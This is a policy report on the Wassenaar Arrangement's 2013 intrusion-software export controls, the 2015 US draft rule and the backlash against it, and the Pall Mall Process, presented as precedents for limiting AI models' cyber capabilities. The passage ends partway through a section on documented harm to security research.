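# Wassenaar's intrusion-software controls and the Pall Mall Process as precedents for limits on AI cyber capability

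## How hacking tools are traded and how states try to limit them

The commercial trade in hacking tools gives governments ways to break into other people's phones and computers. Two international efforts, neither based on a treaty, have tried to restrain it. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and sensitive technology, agreed in 2013 that its members should require licenses to export some of these tools. The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France began in 2024, asks governments and companies to accept voluntary standards for making, selling and using them. Both now come up in debates about limiting AI models' cyber capabilities, since anyone who drafts such a limit has to define what is dangerous, avoid restricting defensive work, get rival states to agree and detect violations.

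### From a flaw to a watched phone

All software contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider do things the owner never permitted. Say a researcher finds such a flaw in the part of a messaging app that opens pictures. If the app's maker doesn't know about the flaw, and so has no fix for it, it is called a zero-day. The researcher can either sell the flaw or report it to the maker, who will then repair it. Reporting it is called vulnerability disclosure.

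Most buyers want an exploit, not just a description of a flaw. An exploit is code or a technique that uses the flaw to make the phone do something its owner did not permit. Some companies only develop exploits. Bromley and Brockmann (2026) interviewed a representative of one such company for *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls to Transfers*, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute published with British government funding. The company's customers include governments and private firms that build or run spyware.

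The next link is the spyware vendor, a company that sells governments the means to break into phones or computers and watch their users. The vendor combines the exploit with a program that hides on the phone and a server from which the customer can control it, then sells the package to a government agency such as a police force. An officer enters the target's phone number, and the target receives a picture message containing the exploit, which breaks into the phone and lets the hidden program install itself. The officer can then read messages, track the phone's location and record calls, while the researcher who found the flaw may never learn whose phone it was.

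Instead of buying software, a customer can also hire hackers, who break in on request and hand over the results. The Pall Mall Process calls everything on this market commercial cyber intrusion capabilities (CCICs). A working definition that the organisers circulated in 2024 covers tools and services from cyber intrusion companies, along with similar high-end capabilities that other companies develop. The 2025 code for governments does not define the term, but Bromley and Brockmann report that British and French officials focus on spyware, hacking services, and the flaws and exploits that both rely on.

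Demand for hacking tools comes largely from police and intelligence agencies. Bromley and Maletta (2025), in *Export Controls and Spyware*, trace this demand to encryption. Since the early 2000s, governments have argued that an order to a telephone company no longer yields readable messages, and their agencies have turned to breaking into devices. Many larger states can build some of these tools, though even rich governments buy some. Most states cannot build them and buy all they use. Bromley and Maletta found 43 companies making spyware in 18 states, 25 of them in India, Israel and Italy. The true number is probably higher, because they included only companies whose products they were fairly certain about, and they warn that sources on China and Russia are thin. Messieh (2024), in *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*, used a broader scope and mapped connections among 435 entities in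 42 countries.

Police use the tools against organised crime, but governments have also used them against journalists and political opponents, including in European democracies. The long supply chain makes it hard to say who is responsible. In *From the cyber proliferation threat all the way to Pall Mall*, an account from inside Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, Annabel W describes how hard it is to judge intent when the developer, seller or investor is a step or more removed from the attack. In 2023 the centre assessed that the market would "almost certainly" grow over the following five years.

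### What a rule can limit

*Cyber (Dis)armament in Practice* (Benincasa, 2026) argues that a cyber capability is an assemblage of technical and human parts, with software flaws often providing the way in, rather than a discrete weapon like a warhead, which an arms inspector can count. Any limit therefore has to specify which part it covers and at what stage of the capability's life it applies.

A rule can restrict a capability at four points. In the example, these are development (writing the exploit), possession (keeping a working exploit while the flaw stays unreported), transfer (selling it to a foreign police force) and use (such as breaking into a journalist's phone). *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares security agreements and shows that the treaty banning chemical weapons covers all four. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer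 or use such weapons, and they must destroy the ones they have.

Wassenaar's controls apply only to transfers. A state can build spyware for its own agencies, or import it and use it against its own opposition, without breaking any Wassenaar commitment. The Pall Mall Process's *Code of Practice for States* is voluntary but broader, covering "development, facilitation, purchase, transfer and use".

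Hacking capability can be sold without a clear transfer of the tools. Hackers for hire can break into a phone and send the customer its contents without any controlled item crossing a border, and one official told Bromley and Brockmann that other laws might deal better with such services. Some vendors keep the spyware on their own servers and let the customer log in. States disagree about whether this is an export and, if so, who the exporter is.

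### How an export control works

An export control is a national rule that requires a government licence before a listed item goes to a foreign recipient. For example, an Italian vendor would need a licence to sell listed spyware to a police force outside Europe.

The vendor first checks the control list, a catalogue of technical descriptions. Spyware appears there as a dual-use item, a category covering goods, programs and know-how with both civilian and military or security uses. Lasers and radio equipment are older examples. Bromley and Maletta prefer to call spyware "single-use", because its makers design it solely for police and intelligence agencies. "Dual-use" suits exploits better, because a company testing its own defences may need the same code as an attacker.

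Then the vendor classifies the product by comparing it with the entries on the list. A product that does the same job as a listed item is covered by the list only if it also meets the technical standard in the entry. Companies have reportedly sold phone data extraction tools without a licence because the tools fell outside the wording. To close such gaps, many governments have a catch-all control, a power to require a licence for an unlisted item when the buyer or the likely use is worrying. The European Union created one for surveillance tools in 2021, but Bromley and Brockmann knew of no report that any member state had used it.

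If the product is on the list, the vendor applies for a licence. Wassenaar's guidelines call for a description of the item and its performance, its quantity and value, its intended use, and the names of the applicant, purchaser and end-user. For spyware, a government may also ask for the contract and details of any built-in safeguards against misuse. Whatever the decision, the application gives officials a record of who is selling what to whom, which is useful because the market is secretive.

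Officials from several ministries usually weigh the application and refer the most sensitive cases to politicians. For spyware and similar tools, Bromley and Brockmann report that national officials have called it particularly useful to involve the foreign ministry, intelligence agencies and the embassy in the buyer's country. EU rules require refusal where there is a "clear risk" that the buyer might use the item for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. The test applies to sales to armed forces, internal security forces and similar bodies, so a sale to a private company may escape it. Wassenaar recommends a human-rights check for conventional weapons but has no equivalent for dual-use items, which include spyware.

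The government can grant the licence, grant it with conditions on how the buyer uses the product, or refuse it. In many states the vendor can challenge a refusal in court, and the government may then have to show that the risk was real. The risk is harder to show for spyware than for rifles because the link between the product and the abuse is less direct. A vendor that exports without a licence risks prosecution under national law.

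Software can leave a country without passing through customs, so export controls also cover "intangible" transfers by email, through cloud servers or in conversation. American law also treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export".

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The list that the Italian vendor consults comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement by way of EU law. The arrangement succeeded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which Western states kept sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page, CoCom's 17 members decided in November 1993 to end it, and it closed on 31 March 1994. Russia joined the talks on a successor in 1995, and 33 founding states agreed the new arrangement's basic document in July 1996.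 The arrangement is named after the suburb of The Hague where negotiators had reached the deal.

The Arrangement now has 42 participating states, a number the head of its secretariat repeated in August (Molnár 2026, *General Debate Statement*). Russia, the United States, India and nearly all EU members belong, but China and Israel do not. Israel has 11 of the 43 spyware makers that Bromley and Maletta counted, but it copies the Wassenaar dual-use list into its own law. At least 21 other non-members apply that list or the EU's version of it. Comparing the company count with the states that apply the list shows that, on paper, 41 of the 43 makers work under a government that applies it, and the other two are in China. Gaps in membership therefore explain little of the spyware trade, and what each government does with the list matters more.

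Each state in the Wassenaar Arrangement decides for itself whether to grant an export licence. Members report certain dual-use transfers and refusals to one another every six months, but, as the Arms Control Association points out, one member may approve a sale that another has refused. A small secretariat in Vienna runs meetings. Wasil and colleagues note that the Arrangement has no formal powers of inspection or enforcement, unlike the chemical weapons treaty, whose inspectors can arrive at short notice.

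Members take every decision by consensus, so a single state can block a new entry on the list. This mattered less while the members broadly agreed. Bromley and Maletta report that agreement on new categories for emerging technologies has become harder to reach since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Wasil and colleagues write that Russia has used its seat to impede updates, that other states have written their own controls outside the Arrangement, and that no procedure exists for expelling a member. Members still edit the lists each year, though large additions are difficult. Molnár describes the lists as "updated annually", and the Wassenaar Arrangement (2025) scheduled its next plenary for Vienna in December 2026.

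### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024, at a conference of states, technology companies, investors, researchers and civil society groups. It produces soft law, written commitments that do not legally bind states. Participants organise the work under four headings: accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. So far the process has produced a code for governments and, in November 2026, guidelines for companies that make, sell or finance commercial cyber intrusion capabilities. Both texts rely on export controls, so the process supplements the Wassenaar list. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company guidelines carry no penalties and that governments are supposed to apply pressure as buyers of the tools and licensers of their export. Human rights groups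 say the guidelines fall short, according to *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026).

### Why AI brings both efforts back into debate

Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it used to require skills that few people had. AI models can now do both, which adds a new source of exploits at the start of the supply chain. In the statement Martin quotes, the French foreign ministry listed artificial intelligence and growing automation among the issues that Pall Mall participants still have to take up.

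Some people want international limits on AI models. One design uses a capability threshold, a measured level of ability at which a rule begins to apply. In the most drastic proposals, reaching the threshold would trigger a halt, an agreed stop to training models beyond some point. Wassenaar and Pall Mall are the closest existing attempts to limit the means of breaking into computers, but a halt would restrict development, while Wassenaar restricts only transfer. Wasil and colleagues examined Wassenaar alongside the nuclear, chemical and biological agreements in a study meant to inform AI agreements. They treated it mainly as a warning that requiring consensus can cause gridlock.

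### Timeline, 2013 to 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Wassenaar states add entries on systems connected with "intrusion software", their term for software that evades or defeats a device's protections in order to take data or run outside instructions | Bromley and Maletta |
| 2014 | The EU copies the entries into its own dual-use list | Bromley and Brockmann |
| August 2015 | Britain publishes guidance on what the entries cover | Bromley and Brockmann |
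| 2017 | Wassenaar states add notes exempting vulnerability disclosure and the response to cyber incidents | Bromley and Maletta |
| 2019 | Wassenaar states add entries on digital forensics tools and on software for analysing communications data | Bromley and Maletta |
| May 2021 | The EU adopts a new dual-use regulation with a catch-all for surveillance tools | Bromley and Brockmann |
| February 2022 | Russia invades Ukraine on a full scale, and agreement within Wassenaar becomes harder | Bromley and Maletta |
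| 2023 | The United States launches a joint statement of governments against the misuse of commercial spyware | Bromley and Maletta |
| February 2024 | Britain and France launch the Pall Mall Process | Annabel W |
| April 2025 | Pall Mall states adopt the Code of Practice for States | Bromley and Brockmann |
| 11 November 2026 | Fourteen governments adopt the Pall Mall Industry Guidelines | Martin |

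## Defining the controlled item: the 2013 text

Wassenaar's member states aimed their 2013 spyware entries at the kind of product that two European companies, FinFisher and Hacking Team, were selling to police and intelligence agencies. Such products were hard to define legally because people who defend computers use many of the same techniques every day.

### Where the entries came from

*Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, Anderson's study for the digital-rights group Access, uses brochures, contracts and leaked manuals to reconstruct what these companies sold. In June 2010 FinFisher, then called Gamma, was working with a partner firm to supply a customer in Oman with equipment that inserts spyware into files as people download them. The deal included 45 billable days of work, such as network analysis, installation and training.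 In Turkmenistan the same product gave the authorities access to all of the country's international internet traffic.

Existing export rules were poorly suited to such products. Britain reportedly began to control exports of FinFisher's spyware in 2012 because it contained encryption, which was already on the control list. Encryption was incidental to the product's purpose, and the rule did not address breaking into phones.

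Privacy International, a British campaign group, counts itself in *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* among those who had called for export controls to protect people from surveillance. Legislators in Europe and the United States had also asked for tighter limits. Britain then proposed the entry on intrusion software, according to Export Law Blog's *More Details Emerge on Multilateral Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2013). France proposed a companion entry on systems that search the traffic of a national-scale network for named individuals and map who knows whom.

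British officials later justified the intrusion entry by citing both the use of such tools "to breach human rights" and the risk to national security, according to iTnews' *Infosec pros hit back over new UK software export controls*. Accounts of the entry often omit the national security reason, though it helps explain why the wording covers more than spying on dissidents.

The member states approved both entries in December 2013. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013) lists them among dozens of amendments on lasers, explosives and machine tools. Privacy International cautiously welcomed the entries but complained that governments had not engaged with outsiders beforehand. Marietje Schaake, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, called the agreement a crucial first step that "lacks precision". She warned that it would miss some dangerous technologies and might cover harmless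 ones.

### The definition, clause by clause

cyberwar.nl's *"Intrusion software" now export-controlled as "dual-use" under Wassenaar Arrangement* (2013) reproduces the original text in full. To count as intrusion software, a program has to meet an evasion condition and also perform at least one of two functions.

The evasion condition is that someone has "specially designed or modified" the program either to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat protective countermeasures. Monitoring tools include antivirus products, firewalls and systems that watch a network for break-ins. Protective countermeasures are techniques that keep code running safely, and the text names three:

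- Data Execution Prevention stops the processor from running instructions stored in memory meant for data.
- Address Space Layout Randomisation (ASLR) puts the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory, so that an attacker does not know where to find them.
- Sandboxing confines a program to a small part of the device, so that taking over one app does not mean taking over the phone.

One of the two functions is taking data from a device or changing data on it. Almost any program changes some data, so this function alone would describe most software. The evasion condition is therefore almost the only part of the definition that excludes ordinary software.

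The other function is changing "the standard execution path of a program or process" so that it runs instructions from outside. In the earlier example of the picture message, a messaging app would normally read the picture file and display the image, but a malicious picture makes the app run instructions hidden in the file instead. The execution-path function describes this exploit, while the data function describes the spyware that the exploit allows onto the phone.

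Neither part of the definition mentions the owner's permission. The definition may therefore cover software that a security firm uses to break into a bank's network at the bank's request, as well as software used by a secret police force.

A note excludes hypervisors, which run several virtual computers on one machine; debuggers, which let a programmer pause a program and inspect or alter it; and reverse-engineering tools, which help people work out how a finished program functions. It also excludes digital rights management, which restricts the copying of films and games, and asset-tracking software that a manufacturer, administrator or user installs to find a lost or stolen device. Anderson saw little danger that spyware vendors would relabel their products to fit these exclusions. Asset tracking, for instance, implies that the person tracking the device owns it, and the software should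 not need to evade antivirus programs. Privacy International found it unclear why the drafters had excluded debuggers but not security research products in general.

### Why the entries leave out intrusion software itself

The states defined intrusion software but put only related items on the control list, not intrusion software itself. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Dual-Use List* (2015) still has the entries in their original form, in the chapter on computers. Three of them mention intrusion software by name, and two general entries in the same chapter extend the control to the means of making the listed products.

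| Entry | What it covers | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 4.A.5 | Systems, equipment and components for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software | A device inside an internet provider's network that adds spyware to downloads |
| 4.D.4 | Software for the same purposes | The program from which a police officer runs the spyware |
| 4.E.1.c | "Technology", meaning specific information, for developing intrusion software | Confidential design notes for spyware |
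| 4.D.1.a | Software for developing or producing the listed equipment and software | A purpose-built tool for making the officer's program |
| 4.E.1.a | Technology for developing, producing or using the listed equipment and software | Design documents for the officer's program |

John King, a British export-control official, explained why the list does not cover intrusion software itself in a presentation included in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017). He noted that each instance of intrusion software is different, and that if the list covered the software itself, any infected device could cause an export violation. For example, a business traveller with spyware on their laptop would unknowingly be carrying a listed item through the airport.

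The drafters had another reason, which they gave to Privacy International. Antivirus companies and researchers constantly send each other samples of malicious software to study, and a control on the software itself would have hindered that exchange.

Under these entries, FinSpy, the FinFisher program that sits on a victim's device, needs no licence, even though the company charged at least €1,170 for each device a customer wanted to infect. The servers and control programs that make FinSpy usable do need one. This distinction makes practical sense because copies of the spyware multiply and end up in unpredictable places, including on the computers of people trying to remove it. The control system goes from a known seller to a known buyer, so an exporter can apply for a licence to send it.

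Entry 4.E.1.c departs from this pattern by covering the knowledge needed to develop intrusion software itself. The 2013 text can therefore require a licence for an explanation of how to write an exploit, even though it does not list the finished exploit.

### Five items under the 2013 text

To classify a product, an exporter has to identify the intrusion software involved, check whether the product has one of the listed relations to it, and then look for an exemption. Besides the exclusions in the definition, two general notes provide exemptions. The General Software Note exempts software in the public domain, as well as software that anyone can buy from stock without restriction and install without substantial help from the supplier. The General Technology Note exempts published information and basic scientific research. The discussion below applies the original wording, before members added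 further exemptions in 2017.

Hacking Team's spyware console listed infected devices, displayed the data collected from them and let the operator configure new copies of the spyware. The spyware met the definition of intrusion software because it hid from antivirus products and extracted data. The console existed to create and operate that spyware, so it falls under 4.D.4. The exemption for publicly available software does not apply, because Hacking Team said it sold only to governments, and such systems need substantial vendor support.

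That exemption does help sellers of cheap spyware. Anderson reads the entries as excluding Blackshades, a spying program that anyone could buy online for $40, although attackers with links to governments had used it against dissidents. The entries therefore cover expensive spyware sold to governments but omit a cheap program that can harm the same people. American prosecutors have instead pursued some sellers of retail spyware under wiretapping laws.

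**A penetration-testing framework.** Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Many testers use a framework such as Metasploit, which can use exploits to gain remote access to a machine. A framework that launches exploits and then communicates with the code it has planted comes close to the wording of 4.D.4. According to Anderson, Metasploit is outside the control only because it is publicly available. King's slides make the same distinction, listing "penetration testing software" among the examples of controlled items and open-source penetration-testing software among the uncontrolled ones.

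So the answer depends on how the maker distributes the tool, which creates an awkward incentive to sell to anyone. Some makers sell only to security professionals, to keep their tools away from criminals. These makers don't sell "without restriction" and may lose the exemption, while a rival that gives the same code to everyone keeps it.

A debugger can halt another program, divert it and make it do something new, which is close to the execution-path function. The definition excludes debuggers by name, so an ordinary one needs no licence, and neither do tools made specifically for building debuggers. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software...*, identify a problem with the component that does the diverting. Researchers often develop and share such components separately, without the user interface of a finished debugger. A judge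 might well decide that the component is not a debugger, so the exclusion does not apply.

A web browser's automatic updater fetches code from outside and changes what is on the computer, but it is not normally a listed item. A browser update is not designed to hide from antivirus software or defeat a protection, so the updater is not delivering intrusion software.

Some updates are harder to classify. Servers that cannot stop for repairs may need "hot-patching", in which one program repairs another that is still running. The patching program typically has to search memory for the pieces that ASLR has scattered. Bratus and colleagues argue that such a search "defeats" ASLR in the plain sense of the word. If they are right, the patching program is intrusion software. The list would not cover the program itself, but it would cover tools specially designed to produce or deliver it. FinFisher,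 by contrast, sold a program for building fake websites that offered victims a software update containing spyware. That program is clearly a delivery tool under 4.D.4, though the installation it sets off may look much like a genuine update.

A written explanation of an exploit is not software, so the relevant entry is 4.E.1.c. If a researcher publishes the explanation, the General Technology Note exempts it from control. If the researcher sends it privately to someone abroad, control depends on whether it contains information for developing intrusion software.

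Britain tried to settle this in guidance issued in August 2015. As iTnews describes it, the guidance treated an analysis as controlled if it explained how to get past countermeasures and run instructions from outside. An analysis would probably be exempt if it only described opening the calculator program, the traditional way to show that an exploit works. Tom Cross, the chief technology officer of a security start-up, replied that an exploit that can open the calculator is already running outside instructions. An attacker can substitute a different program, so the calculator test does not separate harmless explanations from dangerous ones. King's 2017 slides list reports to bug bounty schemes, in which companies pay researchers for finding flaws, as uncontrolled, but give no rule for telling such a report from a controlled explanation.

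### The objection that the definition describes ordinary programming

Bratus and colleagues did not oppose controlling surveillance tools, but they objected that the drafters had described techniques when they meant to describe a use of those techniques. They argued that changing the path of a running program is as basic to software engineering as sawing is to carpentry.

Their main example is Detours, a Microsoft code library that rewrites parts of another program in memory to redirect its function calls, a technique known as hooking. Programmers use Detours to find errors, monitor software and apply security fixes, and malware writers use it too. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, also installed itself by altering the operating system's normal execution path, which let it protect users before Microsoft provided a solution.

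The idea of a "standard" path is also doubtful. In 2014 the Firefox browser had more than ten thousand official add-ons, each of which mixed outside instructions with the browser's own. Bratus and colleagues suggest reading "standard" as "expected by developers", but much useful software does things the original developers never expected.

In their view, listing exceptions does not solve the problem, because the definition describes single operations while the exclusions cover whole products. New products will keep combining the same operations in ways that no list can anticipate.

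Their objection to the two-step design is less obvious and probably more serious. Programmers make progress by automating what they used to do by hand. They move a task from one program into a shared library, and then into a tool that writes the code automatically. The 2013 text does not control a researcher's handwritten exploit, but its word "generation" covers a tool that generates exploits.

Defenders need such tools. Complex software contains more errors than anyone can fix at once, and a working exploit proves that a particular error is dangerous and should be fixed first. Automatic exploit generation, a field that was developing quickly at the time, aims to provide this proof. Bratus and colleagues also give an example from an older branch of research. Attackers had learned to build exploits by stringing together fragments of code already present in a program. When software makers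 designed early defences, they did not consider that a machine could find the fragments. They could not test those defences properly until researchers built tools that automated the work.

Some of the examples are stronger than others. Bratus and colleagues call the change of execution path the "centerpiece" of the definition, and several of their examples meet only that part. A Firefox add-on does not hide from antivirus software or defeat a protection, so it is not intrusion software, however much it changes the browser. The same is true of many uses of Detours, and Anderson places BlackICE outside the definition. Hot-patching and exploit generation are stronger examples because the software has to get past a protection.

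Anderson and Bratus also disagree about fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of malformed inputs to other software to see what breaks. Anderson groups them with debuggers, which the definition excludes. Bratus and colleagues consider them listed items because they automate a crucial step in developing an exploit, and the best ones also produce the exploit itself. Both readings are defensible for some fuzzers, which is a problem because engineers are supposed to apply the text to their own work.

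Drafters had already answered such worries in conversations with Privacy International and the legal website Just Security. They said they wanted to curb trade in large commercial systems such as FinFisher, not to restrict the exploits and malicious code that researchers use. The two-step design and the list of exclusions were meant to protect research. A tool that could merely help deliver intrusion software would stay uncontrolled, because the entries cover only items specially designed for that purpose. Privacy International added that licensing officials did not want pointless work and that prosecutors could decline to bring a case.

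Bratus and colleagues accepted the reason for leaving malicious code off the list, but they did not think the design achieved its aim. Besides samples, they wrote, researchers now exchange recipes and tools for finding flaws and generating exploits, which the entries do cover. The assurance about prosecutors is also weaker than it sounds, because a researcher deciding whether to email a colleague abroad has to go by the text and cannot know how an official in another country will use discretion.

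Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead. They defined this as programs designed to send out data that the programs did not create, without informed permission from the data's creator or from a user or administrator of the computer. This definition takes account of consent, which the 2013 text does not, and it describes spyware well, since spyware is of little use unless the data reaches the person spying. But it would not cover a tool that breaks into a power station and shuts it down without sending any data back. That gap may be acceptable to someone concerned only with protecting dissidents, but the British government had also given national security as a reason for the control.

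### The weight on "specially designed"

The scope of entry 4.D.4 depends heavily on the words "specially designed". Without them, the entry would cover any software that can help to produce or deliver intrusion software, including ordinary email programs and the compilers that turn almost all programmers' code into working programs.

Other entries in the same chapter use numerical thresholds to define what is controlled. A computer is on the list if its calculating speed exceeds a fixed figure, and in December 2013 the states updated that entry by raising the figure from 3 to 8 "weighted teraflops". An engineer can calculate whether a computer exceeds the threshold, but no comparable measurement shows what a piece of software is for.

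The list also came without an agreed meaning for "specially designed". According to Privacy International, most countries had no definition of the term, and the United States ran an online tool to help exporters apply it. Anderson calls it a defined Wassenaar term, but the definition in the study's appendix comes from American regulations. Under that definition, an item qualifies if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding" what the entry describes. This test is workable for a console that only runs spyware, but it helps less with a general-purpose attack tool, whose properties are equally useful to testers and spies.

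The words "or modified" broaden the control further. An ordinary USB stick is not on the list, but FinFisher sold sticks it had altered to infect a computer when plugged in, and 4.A.5 covers those.

An example from Just Security shows how hard it can be to tell whether code is "specially designed" to install intrusion software. A short program contains a command to install a piece of intrusion software, but that command may be the same one that would install anything else. If only the file name differs, a vendor could remove the listed feature in seconds.

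Anderson proposed that officials look beyond the code and ask whether the product works only with a particular company's spyware, whether the maker advertises it for surveillance, and whether only police and intelligence agencies can buy it. These criteria make FinFisher's network equipment easy to classify, even though some advertising systems alter internet traffic in much the same way. The approach fits the products that worried the drafters. But an exporter cannot classify software from its technical features alone, and two similar programs can receive different classifications because their marketing and customers differ.

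When the United States proposed its own version of the rules in 2015, joint comments from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015), a digital-rights group, singled out two places where the wording was still too broad. The comments asked for guidance on "generation" that would exempt certain development tools, and for the technology entry to apply only to transfers to government users or for military or police purposes.

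Governments still disagree about whether the controls cover exploits, the most basic product on the market. Privacy International understood from the drafters that zero-day exploits would stay off the list, because an exploit can be useful for delivering spyware without being specially designed to deliver it. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) takes a similar view in its *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022), where it says that an unpublished exploit is not a listed item, though information for developing one can be. If a program is itself intrusion software and also controls or delivers other intrusion software, BIS treats it as intrusion software, which is not listed.

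Bromley and Brockmann report that some other governments have said the entries do cover transfers of flaws and exploits. One official told them the only exception was for transfers connected with vulnerability disclosure, and the exploit company they interviewed also believed its exports were covered. The definition of intrusion software is still in the December 2025 list, so a company selling the same exploit from two member states may need a licence in one but not the other.

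## Exempting defensive research: the 2015 backlash and the 2017 changes

The United States agreed to the intrusion-software entries in 2013 but was slow to write them into its own rules. It usually adopts new Wassenaar entries as final rules, without public comment. While drafting these rules, Commerce Department officials began to worry that the entry on technology for developing intrusion software would hinder the people who defend American networks. Wolf (2016), then the assistant secretary in charge of export controls, told Congress in *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf* that the department had therefore taken the "unprecedented step" of publishing a draft and asking companies how it would affect them.

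### The draft of 20 May 2015

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed requiring a licence to export the listed items to any country except Canada. According to the draft, these items included penetration-testing products and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers".

American export law has standing exceptions that let companies ship many listed items without applying for a licence each time. The draft removed nearly all of them for these products, leaving little more than an exception for exports to or on behalf of the US government. Mass-market security software lost its usual exemption, as did products that companies had been exporting under the more lenient rules for encryption. The draft had no exception for a company sending a tool to its own office abroad. Commerce expected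 to offset some of this by issuing broad licences for certain users and destinations.

Officials would look favourably on exports to most foreign subsidiaries of American companies, to business partners in friendly countries, and to the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. They would judge other applications case by case, with human rights as one consideration. But by default they would refuse any item that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit is software that hides an intruder's presence on a machine and lets the intruder keep control of it. Applicants would have to explain how their product excluded such functions, or say that it didn't, and hand over the relevant source code if Commerce asked.

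Commerce later said, in published answers to frequently asked questions, that the presumption of refusal applied to products built to carry or deliver a zero-day exploit, not to the exploit itself. Bratus (2015), the Dartmouth computer scientist who had led the 2014 critique of the definition, disputed the answers in a formal comment, arguing that "zero-day" has no fixed meaning because a flaw can be new to one company and familiar to another. Some antivirus products also use rootkit techniques to monitor the rest of the system.

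The draft made no exception for deemed exports either. Bratus supervised foreign graduate students and often worked with manufacturers under confidentiality agreements. His group could not have obtained electricity-grid devices for its security research without such an agreement. The draft did not cover information that a lab meant to publish, but if the manufacturer wanted the details kept private, a professor might have needed a licence to explain an exploit to a foreign student in the same room.

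### Objections from companies and researchers

Commerce received 264 comments, and Wolf described virtually all of them as negative. Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, estimated that the company would have to request thousands of licences, "maybe even tens of thousands", because its engineers discuss flaws across many countries by email, in bug-tracking systems, over chat and in person. They wanted a standing exception for anyone reporting a flaw to a manufacturer, and freedom for global companies to share information with their own engineers. They also argued that the only real remedy was for Wassenaar's members to change the control-list entries.

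Security firms repeated these objections at a hearing in January 2016, transcribed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Wassenaar* (2017). Cheri McGuire of Symantec said the company would need at least 1,000 new licences, compared with fewer than a dozen at the time, and that each application took six months on average to develop. Commerce had estimated 58 minutes of paperwork per application, which covered filling in the form but not the legal and technical work behind it. Cristin Flynn Goodwin of Microsoft said the company received over 1,000 flaw reports a year and might need three to five licences for each. These were the firms' own forecasts, and they depended partly on how many broad licences Commerce would grant, which was still unknown.

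The firms worried about delay as much as volume. Goodwin described a German infrastructure company that suspects an intruder on its network and calls in American specialists. The specialists would have to wait for a licence before using their tools, and the intruder could stay for weeks.

Beyond his objections to the paperwork, Bratus argued that the controls could cover malware sandboxes, the sealed environments in which defenders run captured malicious software to see what it does. A sandbox has to exchange data with the malware, so it could count as software specially designed for "communication with" intrusion software. Security competitions and training courses raised a similar problem, since participants practise by attacking deliberately weak programs. Both problems came from Wassenaar's wording rather than from anything Commerce had added.

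The Department of Homeland Security also wanted the government to re-examine the draft. American negotiators had believed in 2013 that they were agreeing to a narrow control on a few products. Wolf said that Commerce's industry advisers had raised no objection. McGuire said that, as far as Symantec knew, the advisory groups had included no cybersecurity companies, and that the groups had seen wording that differed from the text the members adopted.

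### One flaw report under the draft

Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a German company's phone software and writes an exploit that gets past the phone's protections. The researcher wants to send everything to the company, and neither side plans to publish the details. Commerce answered questions about nearly this situation, and its answers imply the following.

| Step | Licence under the 2015 draft? |
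|---|---|
| Finding the flaw and writing the exploit alone | No, because no transfer takes place |
| Explaining the exploit method to a foreign colleague in the Boston lab | Yes, as a deemed export |
| Telling the German company where the flaw is and what causes it | No |
| Sending the company the exploit code | No |
| Explaining how to develop the exploit so that it works reliably against the phone's protections | Yes |
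| Sending a private, purpose-built tool that generates such exploits | Yes, with a presumption of refusal if it supports zero-days |

Because of the two-step design of the 2013 text, the researcher could freely send a working exploit but not the instructions for making it. Those instructions may be the most useful part for the person fixing the flaw. Bratus pointed out that a vendor without them often blocks only the particular attack in the sample and leaves the underlying weakness in place.

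The researcher could avoid needing a licence by agreeing with the company to publish the explanation. This would work poorly for power stations and other systems whose owners cannot update them quickly, and Bratus noted that many reports are never published for that reason. Applying for a licence might not have worked either. The draft's presumption of refusal applied to listed items in general, including technology, and an explanation of how to exploit an unknown flaw could easily seem to support a zero-day capability. Even the third row of the table was disputed. Commerce had given an assurance that information about a flaw and its causes would not need a licence, but Martin and Willis believed it sometimes might.

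Iain Mulholland of VMware, a large American software company, described a real report that involved more people. It came from a researcher in Poland whose parent company was in the Netherlands. VMware's response team was in the United States and Canada, its patch developers were in India, and some of its American staff were foreign nationals. Mulholland counted licences for communication from Poland to the Netherlands, from each of those countries to the United States, and from the United States to Canada, as well as for several conversations inside the United States.

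The count is too high. The American draft exempted exports to Canada, did not cover the sample exploit code itself, and could not govern what a researcher sent out of Poland. But Mulholland's list also omitted the transfer from the United States to India, which would have needed a licence if it included unpublished instructions for developing the exploit. Even with these corrections, the engineers writing the patch would have been among those waiting for licences.

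### Documented harm and predicted harm

The American draft never took effect. The best-documented cases of people curtailing research because of the entries are few and come from other countries.

Mobile Pwn2Own is a contest in which researchers win money for breaking into phones. Its sponsor, Hewlett-Packard's Zero Day Initiative, bought the flaws and immediately passed the details to the manufacturers. It withdrew from the November 2015 contest in Japan. The company cited the "complexity of obtaining real-time import/export licenses" in Wassenaar countries, according to SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*. Jewel Timpe, a manager at HP, told the news site Threatpost that the company had found no clear way to make the transfers as fast as the contest required.

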